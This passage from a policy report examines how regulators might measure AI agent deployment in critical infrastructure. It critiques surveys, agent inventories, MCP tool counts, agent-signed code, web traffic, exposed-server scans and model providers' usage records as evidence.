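| Unisys | Business and IT leaders; Help Net Security gives no number | Stage reached with agentic AI | Nearly 25% were scaling it; most were testing or in early deployment |

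The Cloud Security Alliance's result implies that up to 85% of organisations had agents in production, against about 1% in the British government's survey. Adoption grew rapidly in the eight months or more between the surveys, but that can't explain all of the difference. The British interviewers phoned mostly small firms, including builders and hotels, and weighted the answers to match the population. The Alliance surveyed IT and security workers, whom few builders employ. If its 228 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, but that margin doesn't include the much larger error that comes from the choice of whom to survey.

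EY's 41%, the share of organisations that let agents make or approve material decisions, has a different denominator from the other figures because EY surveyed only organisations that already used agents. Those organisations also had annual revenue or budgets of at least $250 million, or $1 billion in larger markets. If half of all organisations of that size used agents (an invented figure), the share letting agents make or approve material decisions would be about 20%. EY did not weight the answers. It found that 99% of the organisations surveyed had an agent problem or near miss within a year, but this includes wrong actions that were blocked before they had any effect, and EY did not measure severity.

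Dataiku's figure depends on what each officer counted as one agent. The National also reports that 15% of officers in the United Arab Emirates had more than 500 agents, the highest share of the eight countries. If Dataiku divided its sample evenly between countries, that ranking would depend on about 13 officers' answers.

Deloitte and Unisys both found about a quarter of organisations moving beyond pilots, but they measured different things. Deloitte counted organisations that had put a significant share of their AI experiments of any kind into production, while Unisys counted those expanding agents across business functions. An organisation could be in either group without being in the other, so the similar figures don't confirm each other.

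All five surveys are weak evidence of how common agents are. Sponsors choose the questions and which answers to publicise, and several of these sponsors sell products or advice that look more necessary if agents are widespread and poorly controlled. The surveys are more useful for suggesting what to ask. For example, 21% of EY's respondents let agents initiate financial transactions, which is reason enough for a regulator to ask the operators it oversees whether they do the same.

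### Asking the people who build agents

Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and also interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and 6 with pilots. The interviews help explain the survey's finding that 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

Teams found reliability the hardest problem, and many dealt with it by limiting what the agent could do. One team's agent investigates software faults and writes bug reports, but engineers make the repairs. Other teams require a person's approval at critical steps. When the researchers included prototypes and research systems, the typical number of unsupervised steps went up, which suggests that teams tighten the limits before deploying an agent.

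The questionnaire's design makes the 68% figure slightly ambiguous. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps a system could run before it needed "user" input, and the user could be other software. Software was the main user of 7.5% of the deployed systems, so the input to those systems may not come from a person. Respondents who had built several agents had to choose one to report on, either the one they knew best or the most developed. The researchers advise against treating their results as estimates of how common a practice is.

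Their question about status is a good model for other surveys. Respondents chose among active production, pilot, development, prototype, retired, research or education, and unknown. Only 86 of the 306 respondents explicitly chose production or pilot. A survey that asked them only whether they had an agent could have counted many systems that nobody was using.

### What an inventory should contain

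An operator's own register can record details that a survey can't, such as which agents have access to a control system. IDC, a market research firm, recommends in *Agentic AI is critical infrastructure* (2026) that companies keep a live inventory showing each production agent's owner, version, data sources and access to outside tools. These fields are enough for a security team, but a regulator also needs to know what job the agent does and what would happen without it. The following entry is for an invented water company.

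| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Reads pumping station alarms at night and sends repair crews |
| Owner | Head of network operations |
| Status | In production since 3 March 2026; entry last checked on 1 November |
| Suppliers | Product from company A, model from company B, with the version of each |
| Identity | Its own login, which no person uses |
| Data and tools | Reads alarms and staff rotas; can issue repair orders; cannot control pumps |
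| Autonomy level | 4; needs approval only to hire outside contractors |
| Activity last month | 900 sessions, 310 repair orders |
| Criticality | High; a missed alarm can cut off supply by morning |
| Fallback | Day staff take over at 7 a.m.; nobody has tested a night without the agent |
| How to stop it | The duty manager disables the login; this took four minutes in the last drill |

A company can use such entries to calculate most of the figures that IDC suggests reporting to management, including the share of agents with write access and the time needed to disable one. The dates also matter because, without regular checks, the register fills up with agents that staff stopped using long ago.

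### Why agents escape the register

Agents that staff install themselves, or that come with purchased software, may never appear in an organisation's inventory. Official surveys suggest that organisations miss some AI use. The Office for National Statistics found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while only 35% of businesses reported using it. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the first includes education and self-employed people. But the American supplement found a similar gap within a single survey. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function.

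It is often unclear who should keep the register. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 28% of organisations held security or IT responsible when an agent did something unintended, 25% developers and 18% the business or product owner. Another 15% were unsure.

An operator can look for missing entries by comparing the register with its login system, its purchase records and its network traffic to model providers, and by asking its software suppliers to declare any agents in their products. The login system is only helpful if agents have logins of their own, and many don't. In the same survey, 36% of organisations gave agents dedicated identities, but 43% used shared or generic accounts and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. (Many organisations did more than one of these.)

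This is why most of the surveyed organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. A typical log records which account did something and when. If an engineer's agent uses her account and a repair order is cancelled, the log entry is the same whether she or the agent cancelled it. Nobody can then count the agent's actions or establish who made a mistake. Disabling the account in an emergency would also lock the engineer out. The remedy is to give the agent its own identity and log both the agent and the person it was acting for.

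### Better questions

A regulator or statistical office could put these questions to an operator:

1. In the past month, did any software in which an AI model chooses its own tools change a record, send a message or issue an instruction for your organisation?
2. What job does each such system do, and is it in production, in a pilot, in development or retired?
3. Which of its actions can it take without a person's approval?
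4. Does it have its own login, share one or use an employee's?
5. Which companies supply the product and the underlying model?
6. How many actions that changed something did it take last month, and did that number come from a log or an estimate?
7. If it stopped now, who would do the work, and when did you last test this?
8. Did you answer from a register, system logs, suppliers' declarations or your own knowledge?

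The first question covers a month to include systems that run only occasionally. The analyst can use question 8 to compare answers based on a system check with answers based on memory. If operators that checked their systems report far more agents than operators of similar size that relied on memory, the totals from memory are probably too low.

The wording still needs testing on real operators. The usual method is cognitive testing, in which trial respondents explain what they think each question means. The US Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) describes two rounds of this testing before the latest AI supplement. The British government's survey also went through cognitive testing and still used the term "agentic AI", so testing should include people who have never heard it, such as the manager of a small water company.

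## Reading public traces: agent tools, code and web traffic

Surveys and inventories only work if organisations know which agents they run. Agents also leave traces that outsiders can count without asking anyone. An agent needs tools to act, and developers publish many of these tools on open websites. Coding agents often sign the code they write. An agent that looks something up online sends requests to other companies' servers, and some of the tools that agents reach over the internet also respond to requests from outsiders. Each of these traces is a proxy indicator of something different.

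| Trace | What an outsider counts | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Published tool | Programs on code-sharing sites and registries | What agents could do |
| Download | Installations of those programs | Interest in using them |
| Signed code | Changes to public software that name an agent | Agents writing software |
| Web request | Visits to websites by automated programs | Agents looking things up or acting online |
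| Exposed server | Machines that answer a scanner the way an agent tool would | Tools that are switched on |

Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. An email server, for example, might offer tools for reading and sending messages. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes two ways to run an MCP server. A local server is a package that users install on their own machines, so it leaves a download record but scanners can't reach it. A remote server is a web service that scanners can find, but users don't have to download it, so neither download counts nor scans cover both kinds.

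### How the UK study counted agent tools

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a detailed study of these tools in March 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) started with 73,338 candidate servers. Most of the servers in the final dataset came from a search of the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server". Nearly all the others came from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers.

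Stein removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each remaining project's description and reject projects that were only documentation, were unrelated to MCP or did not clearly define any tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Because this check relied on descriptions, the total includes any tools that developers described but never got to work.

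The model also sorted the tools in three ways:

- **Direct impact:** perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email.
- **Generality:** a narrow tool works in one restricted setting, such as a single company's payment system. A general-purpose tool gives access to an open one, such as the whole web.
- **Task:** the model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. That list is too long for a model to read at once, so it first chose one of 12 broad domains, then a cluster within that domain, then a task.

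To check the labels, Stein recruited up to 14 people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning. Each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Agreement among the people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact | 81% | 0.7 |
| Task domain of a server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Generality | 72% | 0.3 |
| Level of payment autonomy | 83% | 0.42 |

The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance: κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The direct-impact labels are fairly reliable. The task-domain labels are less reliable than their 78% agreement makes them look, because the model put 68% of servers in the software domain. A person who wrote "software" every time without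 reading anything would have agreed with it about 68% of the time.

Next, Stein looked up monthly downloads on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 servers, about a fifth, had download data. The registries record downloads of servers rather than tools, so Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server.

The final step was to estimate the stakes. O\*NET links tasks to occupations and surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Each tool got the score of the occupation it supports. This score is a rough guide, because a tool that tidies medical images gets a score based on the decisions of medical staff. It also doesn't measure criticality, since a decision can harm an employer without affecting an essential service.

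### What the tool counts show

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%, largely because of programs that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

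The shift towards action is probably real, because it also appears among servers published by registered companies, where the action share rose from 21% to 71%. But 13 servers account for 79% of npm downloads, so mislabelling one of them could noticeably change the percentages.

Counting each download of a server as a use of every tool on it also gives more weight to servers with many tools. If one server has 20 action tools, another has a single reading tool, and developers download each server 100 times, action tools account for 2,000 of the 2,100 counted uses, or 95%, even when agents use the two servers equally often.

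Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration. The main exception is finance, which is high-stakes work but has many more action tools than expected from Stein's overall pattern.

### From downloads to deployment

Download counts measure how often a server is installed, not how often agents use it. Suppose a software company's automated tests build a fresh virtual machine 30 times a day and download the same server each time. That would add 900 downloads in a month without an agent doing any real work. Meanwhile, a water company downloads the server once and its agent makes 10,000 tool calls. Download counts would rank the software company far above the water company, even though only the water company's agent used the server for real work. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are piloting, rather than which ones are in routine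 use.

Many deployed agents leave no download record. The registries omit copies that companies keep on their own systems, servers that run remotely, ready-made connectors in products such as Claude, and tools that operators build for themselves. For example, a utility that writes a tool for its own outage system has little reason to publish it, and publishing it could create a security risk.

Developers are also over-represented. IT tools make up 90% of server downloads on npm and PyPI, but 80% of uses on Smithery, which also records some use of remote servers. Both figures are probably too high for agents in general, since even Smithery serves people who set up their own tools.

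Downloads of general-purpose tools don't show which sector an agent works in. A browser tool produces the same download whether the agent books hospital appointments or buys shoes. As these tools gain share, tool counts will reveal less about particular sectors. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", which are published instructions for combining tools to do a specific job. Agents may also start to write their own tools as they need them, and public counts could then fall while deployment rises. Stein expects the method to stop being useful at that point.

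The geographical results need even more caution. Stein's paper puts the US share at about 50% in the results and 57% in the conclusion, and China's at 5% in the text and 11% in a summary table. These shares come from PyPI alone, which has mostly Western users. They also depend on the address of the machine that downloaded the package. If a Danish utility ran its agent in an American data centre, the download would count as American.

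### The payments monitor

Stein also used the data to track payment tools, as part of a collaboration between the institute and the Bank of England. The language model graded each server by what it could do with money. The lowest grade for payment tools covers those that only read information, such as past invoices. The higher grades cover creating a payment request, paying through a company such as PayPal, and paying directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency.

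The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein's text describes them as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which could include read-only ones. Payment servers grew about 34-fold while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold, so the rise may only reflect the overall growth in public tools.

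The monitor's main advantage is speed. A tool for using a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and the official version followed in April. A regulator who noticed the first tool could have begun asking payment firms about agents three months sooner than one who waited for the official version. Stein recommends tool counts for early scanning, followed by surveys and usage data.

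### What the tools reveal about critical sectors

In Stein's breakdown by task, 336 servers support government enforcement and public safety, 190 support transport and logistics, 186 support health care and 19 support energy. Each group accounts for less than 1% of downloads. The breakdown has no separate category for water.

These numbers don't show how many operators use agents, because the categories describe a tool's task rather than its user. A hospital agent that updates spreadsheets would count under business management, while a student's program for monitoring a solar panel would count under energy.

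Small categories are also very sensitive to labelling errors. If the model had mislabelled one in a thousand of the roughly 12,000 software servers as energy, it would have added about 12 entries to a list of 19. An analyst should read every entry in a list that short instead of relying on the total.

Individual examples are more informative. Stein found public servers for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, so agents can already reach such functions. The tools in high-stakes occupations usually handle the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Stein treats these findings as a lower bound, because private systems may contain higher-stakes tools. The bound applies to what agents could do, not to what any hospital or power company has deployed.

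### Code signed by agents

Software developers record their work in commits, which are saved changes to code, and in pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to a project. Many coding agents add their names to both. They also leave instruction files in a project, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code.

Agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, or 110 million, up from 17% in March, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese summary of GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). These pull requests are much better evidence of agents at work than downloads are, since an agent produced each one.

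The count is still likely to be too low. The September figure was about six times the March figure, which implies that pull requests with no detected agent also rose, from roughly 90 million to as many as 165 million. New users may explain much of that increase, but some of it could be unsigned work by agents.

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found signs that agents write more code than their visible traces show. They searched 12,794 projects created after August 2025 for instruction files, signed commits and pull requests from known agents. They found at least one of these traces in 71.8% of the projects, compared with 26.5% of about 128,000 older ones. The typical commit they classified as human added 29 lines in the new projects, compared with 10 in the old ones. They find it implausible that people had begun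 writing so much more code, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits. Users can easily turn off Claude Code's signature, and some other agents may never sign their commits.

Stein compared two ways of detecting AI in 197 MCP projects. A commercial detector classified most of the documentation in 85 of them as AI-written, but only 24 of those 85 had traces of an agent in their code history. Some developers may have used a chatbot for the documentation and written the code themselves, so the gap may overstate how many projects used agents that left no trace.

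Other features of the method push the count up. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an earlier study by the same team, labelled all of the author's commits in a pull request as AI-assisted if the pull request contained one sign of an agent. The sample of new projects may also over-represent those that use agents, because a project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, and a heavily used agent can produce those within days. The number of projects also can't be converted into a number of organisations, as a single developer created more new projects with agent traces than Microsoft did.

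GitHub's breakdown by industry, based on a sample of public projects created since 2022, is the most relevant part for infrastructure. @IT reports that more than 40% of projects in health care and in mining mentioned AI, but agents created less than 3% of their pull requests. In construction, only about a quarter of projects mentioned AI, but agents created about 9% of pull requests, the highest share of any industry. Mentions of AI are therefore a poor proxy for the use of agents. Even pull requests are weak evidence about hospitals, whose own code is mostly private. An agent that writes software for a hospital also creates a different kind of reliance from one that runs its appointments, because the software keeps working if the agent stops.

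### Agents in web traffic

Companies that deliver websites to users can see which visits come from automated programs, or bots. Cloudflare, whose network serves millions of sites, publishes some of the best-known figures. Its *Content Independence Day, one year on* says that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and calls this "agent traffic". SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported that "agentic bots" accounted for 57.4% of web traffic.

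Most bots are not AI agents, so that reading is wrong. Bots also include programs that index pages for search engines and scripts that check whether a site is working. In 2025, people made 43.5% of requests for web pages, bots unrelated to AI made 47.9% and AI bots made 4.2%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The AI figure excludes Google's main crawler, which gathers pages for both search and AI training.

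Most of that 4.2% wasn't agents either, since collecting training data was the largest use of AI bots. The closest category to agents in Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* is "user action", which covers bots that fetch content for a user-directed task. Cloudflare reported that this category grew more than 15-fold during 2025, but it can also include a chatbot that opens one page to answer a question. By June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for training, and over 36% came from crawlers with mixed uses, leaving less than 12% for everything else, including any bots that only carry out users' tasks.

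Request counts also can't be converted into a number of agents. According to an analysis by Decodo, a web data company, described in PPC Land, a person researching a camera might open three or four pages, while an agent doing the same job could send thousands of requests. If developers made their agents more thorough, traffic would rise sharply even with no new deployments.

The opposite error occurs when an agent looks like a person. A bot that follows convention gives its name in each request, but an agent that operates an ordinary browser on an employee's laptop sends the browser's name, so its requests may not look unusual. Stein notes that agents in online spaces built for people are hard to tell apart from human users. This problem is likely to grow, because browser and computer control drove much of the rise in action-tool downloads.

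Akamai, another company that delivers web content, found that traffic from agents fell in nearly every industry after the online sales week in late 2025, while traffic from AI bots overall grew. Akamai attributes the drop to users moving on from experimenting and to many sites being hard for agents to use. The end of the shopping season or a move to agents that Akamai didn't recognise could also explain part of the drop.

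Web traffic is the weakest of these proxies for measuring how far infrastructure relies on agents. An agent that reads pump alarms inside a water company may never visit a public website, so even a perfect count of web agents would miss it.

### Scans for exposed servers

An internet scanner sends MCP's opening message to many addresses and records which ones reply like an MCP server. Such a reply shows that a server is running, which a published description cannot show.

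Counts of MCP servers vary widely between scans. The security company Censys began looking for them on 24 April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses within four days, and by 6 May the total was over 21,000. Most of that two-thirds increase in eight days probably came from the scanner reaching more of the internet, not from new servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 28,715 candidates in two security search engines and confirmed 7,973 of them. Padilla combined eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed only 640 servers, and concluded that no single source covers the population adequately.

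Many servers also disappear within days. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% were gone three days later. An annual count would miss most servers this short-lived, and two careful counts a week apart could list substantially different servers. Public registries, by contrast, can keep listing servers that no longer exist. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes an analysis of 15,465 servers in three registries, in which over 2% of the web addresses no longer worked.

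A running server may not be in real use. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of servers that required no login. Most were tests or demonstrations, but one mistakenly exposed more than 5,000 records from a company's internal customer database. Censys also found what was probably a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers set up to attract attackers. It was named "prod-corp-mcp-server" and displayed what looked like API keys, the codes programs use to log in to services, but none seemed genuine.

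Duplicate servers can make it look as if a whole sector uses agents. Censys sorted servers by the names of their tools and counted 322 in civic and government services, compared with 41 in health care. It also found 319 servers with identical tools, each server named after a local area, such as "425 Eastside Seattle Civic Agent Network". If these belong to the civic category, as seems likely, nearly all the apparent use of agents by governments comes from one project.

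Broader scans cover other AI software. Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% in nine months. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) gives the underlying counts, which rose from 164,088 addresses in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. The largest product, with 113,926 hosts, was n8n, which automates workflows with or without an agent. Control panels for the agent OpenClaw went from two in January to 85,478 in early April. This is strong evidence of rapid uptake, but not of use in critical infrastructure. An earlier preview of the same research, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, had put the October 2025 total at 183,000, about 12% higher. An indicator based on these figures should therefore take its start and end counts from the same edition.

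Scans find only what operators have left open to the internet. They miss the agents of a utility that keeps them behind a firewall, as it should. The count could therefore fall as security improves, even while deployment rises.

A scan can find an important system without revealing who owns it. Censys also scans for industrial control systems, and counted about 134,000 exposed hosts in early 2026. Help Net Security reports that roughly 70% were on consumer or mobile networks, where public records name the telecoms company instead of the operator. A regulator who found an agent's server on such a network would also struggle to work out which water company, if any, was using it.

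## Using the records of model providers

When an agent calls a model in a provider's data centre, the provider records what the agent tried to do, even if the operator keeps no register and the agent leaves no public trace. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others have published analyses of these records. Unlike download counts, the records show agents in use, but they contain very little about electricity, water or transport operators.

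### What a provider can see

Suppose a water company builds an agent on a provider's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. When a pump alarm arrives, the company's software sends the provider a request containing the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and definitions of the available tools, such as one that reads the staff rota and one that issues repair orders. The model replies with a tool call to issue a repair order for station 14. Both the request and the reply pass through the provider's systems.

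After receiving the tool call, the company's software may issue the order, hold it until a manager approves, or discard it because the alarm was a test. The provider learns the result only if the software includes it in a later request, and can't check whether a crew went out. The provider also can't see requests that the company sends to another provider or to a model on the company's own machines. In infrastructure, many requests could go to local models, because an operator preparing to cut its control systems off from outside networks has a reason to run models locally.

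A model provider sees more of an agent's activity when it also makes the agent. For example, Anthropic can follow a session in Claude Code, its coding agent, from start to finish, including each time the user approves an action or interrupts.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used both kinds of record. The API records were a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers. Anthropic had its model Claude read each call in context and score its risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Claude also scored autonomy from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently), and judged whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

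The scores are useful mainly for comparing actions with each other, because Anthropic did not define what each number meant. They don't correspond to the five autonomy levels based on the user's role. The researchers could not read the customers' data themselves for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible.

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible.

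The 73% may be too high. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. This mistake is easy to make when an agent is processing a message that a person wrote. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But customers may also review actions in their own systems, where the provider can't see the reviews, so the true share could be above or below 73%.

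A few clusters resemble work in critical sectors. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy on average, and responding to fire emergencies scored 3.6 and 5.2. Routine monitoring of system health had one of the highest autonomy scores, 8.0, but a risk score of only 1.1. These clusters show that several customers gave Claude such tasks, but not that a hospital or fire service had deployed an agent.

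Claude Code users must approve each action by default, but they can switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

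Some of that difference may exist because the experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat as the number of users grew rapidly. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the growth was confined to the longest turns. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

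These habits may not apply in a control room, because programmers can test an agent's code before releasing it, but a dispatcher may have no safe way to test an instruction to a pump.

### How many actions 0.8% represents

About 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in the sample (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible actions. The sample is only part of Anthropic's traffic. If a provider handled a billion tool calls a month (an invented figure), the same rate would mean 8 million apparently irreversible actions.

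The most worrying actions are irreversible ones that nobody checks. Of all calls, 27% had no apparent human involvement. If the same share applied to the 8,000 irreversible calls, about 2,200 of them would have had none. The real number could be much lower, because developers have good reason to require approval for irreversible actions.

With a sample this large, random sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points either way. Labelling errors could matter far more. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would be false alarms. It could also have missed some irreversible actions. A regulator who wants a better estimate should therefore ask for more checking of the labels before asking for a larger sample.

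Irreversibility is also different from severity. Most emails do little damage, even though nobody can unsend them. Closing a valve is reversible, but a hospital may lose its water in the minutes before an operator reopens it.

### Limits of the API sample

The sample covers one provider, and agents built on other companies' models may do different work. It also dates from late 2025 and early 2026, so it is a poor guide to the volume or mix of agent activity now.

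Each tool call has the same chance of selection, so agents that make many calls are overrepresented. Suppose one software company's agent makes 10,000 calls a day, while 50 water companies each have an agent that makes 20. Software would account for 91% of the calls but only one of the 51 agents. Nearly half of calls are in software engineering, but the share of agents in that field could be different.

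Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a session. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's address, checks the unpaid balance and disconnects the supply. The sample might include only the first call, which looks harmless. For the same reason, Anthropic can't count agents from this data.

Some of the recorded actions never happened. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders go through, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. Several of the riskiest clusters appear to be such tests. Similarly, if a power company rehearsed a blackout with an agent, the agent could appear in the records to control the grid.

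Finally, Anthropic excludes clusters with too few customers or distinct tool calls. This protects privacy, but it could hide the uses that matter most to a regulator. Only a few companies in a country run high-voltage transmission, so an agent doing a job specific to them might never appear in the results.

### Newer figures from providers

Later releases show rapid growth in the use of agents, but most measure tokens, the small units of text that models read and generate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's agent, Codex, with ChatGPT. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Among people with business accounts who used either product in the four weeks to 11 June, 17.3% used Codex, but Codex generated 63.3% of the output tokens.

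OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* leads with a nearly identical figure, 64% for enterprise customers in June. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) explains that the figure reflects both how often customers use Codex and how much output its longer tasks generate, so it should not be read as the share of workers or tasks that involve agents.

A product's name is also only a rough guide to whether an agent is at work. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one outside tool. Counting all Codex use and no ChatGPT use as agent activity would therefore include some plain conversations and leave out some agents.

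OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies, can identify tool use directly. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) used its records to measure "agentic tokens", which are tokens associated with responses that end in a tool call. Their share of all tokens on the service rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 8.5% in September 2025 and 76.8% in September 2026. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and its customers may not be typical.

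Agents' share of tokens also overstates their share of requests. In a sample of OpenRouter traffic from June to October 2026, requests classified as agent tasks used 48,282 tokens on average, compared with 9,477 for requests that were neither agent tasks nor coding. At these averages, if a service received 40 agent requests and 60 of the other requests, the agent requests would account for 77% of tokens.

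Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling, which makes its data more timely. It rated autonomy from 1 to 5 and found that Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because users delegated more to Claude Code when asking for the same type of output. These scores can't continue the series from February, because the February results used a 10-point scale. The report breaks down usage by output and occupation, so it would not distinguish a hospital's accountant from a bank's.

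Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) gives a breakdown by industry, with 16% for software and technology, 13% for manufacturing, 11% for financial institutions and 9% for retail. The data cover agents that customers built with two Microsoft tools and used in November 2025. An agent counted as active if it was in production and had at least one interaction with a user or one autonomous run in 28 days.

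That definition excludes pilots and abandoned agents, so it is closer to deployment than most published measures. But an agent that ran once counts the same as one that handles every alarm at a water company. Microsoft's wording also leaves unclear whether 16% is the software industry's share of all active agents or the share of software companies that have at least one.

OpenAI ranks eight industries by adoption of Codex and by intensity of API use. Professional and technical services came first on both measures, and health care came sixth. The list includes finance but not utilities, transport or government. The ranks don't show how many agents an industry uses. For example, health care could double its use and still be sixth.

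### What it would take to tag calls by sector

A provider would first have to match its customers to industries. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) show in *How Organizations Use AI* that this is feasible. They assigned organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to standard North American industry codes, and separately matched accounts to the financial records of listed American companies. One of their samples has 1,764 organisations and about 17.4 million messages. But they left out the API, through which operators would connect agents they build themselves, and most of the usage they studied was ordinary chat.

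An industry code is only one of the tags that a regulator would need.

| Tag | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's sector | Industry code of the customer's account | The broadest codes put electricity, gas and water together |
| Actual operator | Declarations from software companies that build on the model | The account may belong to a software company rather than the hospital that uses its product |
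| Function | Instructions and tool definitions, sorted by a model | A tool called "update record" could change a prescription or a mailing list |
| Production or test | Separate credentials for tests | Customers would have to use them consistently |
| Session | An identifier attached to related requests | The customer's software would have to supply it |

Providers would need to tag usage by both the customer's sector and the agent's function. An electricity company's account may contain thousands of calls from an agent that edits job advertisements, while an engineering contractor's account contains a few calls from an agent that changes settings at a power station. Tagging by customer alone would count the job advertisement agent under energy and could miss the power station agent. Even with both tags, the provider would not know whether staff could take over from the agent, so the records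 would measure deployment but not reliance.

OpenRouter's data don't identify customers, so Borri and colleagues inferred each listed company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in agentic tokens. This measure reflects investors' expectations as well as actual use, and it can't cover organizations without shares, such as a city's water department.

Finer tags also make it harder to protect customers' identities. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, used only totals that covered at least five users from five customers. It also excluded data subject to Microsoft's rules for keeping European customers' data in Europe. Under the five-customer rule, a country with four transmission operators would have no figure for transmission. Combining the operators with other energy companies would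 produce a figure, but one too broad for a grid regulator.

### Whether providers should report sector totals to government

Reports from a few large providers could cover thousands of operators without each one having to fill in a form. They could arrive monthly, while New York's utilities report twice a year. They could also include agents that an operator doesn't know about and reveal concentration that no single operator can see, such as most of a country's water companies depending on one model.

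A US bill by Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, would let AI providers and their business customers voluntarily send aggregated usage data to the Department of Labor. The department would publish the combined data in a database and summarise them for Congress each year.

The bill is about jobs, and its design would make it a poor source of data on infrastructure. It lists breakdowns by task, place, age and time, but not by industry. Submissions could contain only data at least 91 days old. The public database could not attribute data to a particular provider, so it would not show how many operators depend on the same provider. Because reporting would be voluntary, a fall in the total could mean that a provider had stopped taking part.

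Even reporting only a total can compromise an individual customer's privacy. If a provider reports 50,000 tool calls from three grid operators, two of them could add up their own calls, subtract the result from 50,000 and learn the third's. Sorting calls by function also requires software to examine customers' instructions and data, which some contracts may forbid. The Senate bill bars participants from submitting anything a contract prohibits them from disclosing, so a hospital's confidentiality clause could keep its data out.

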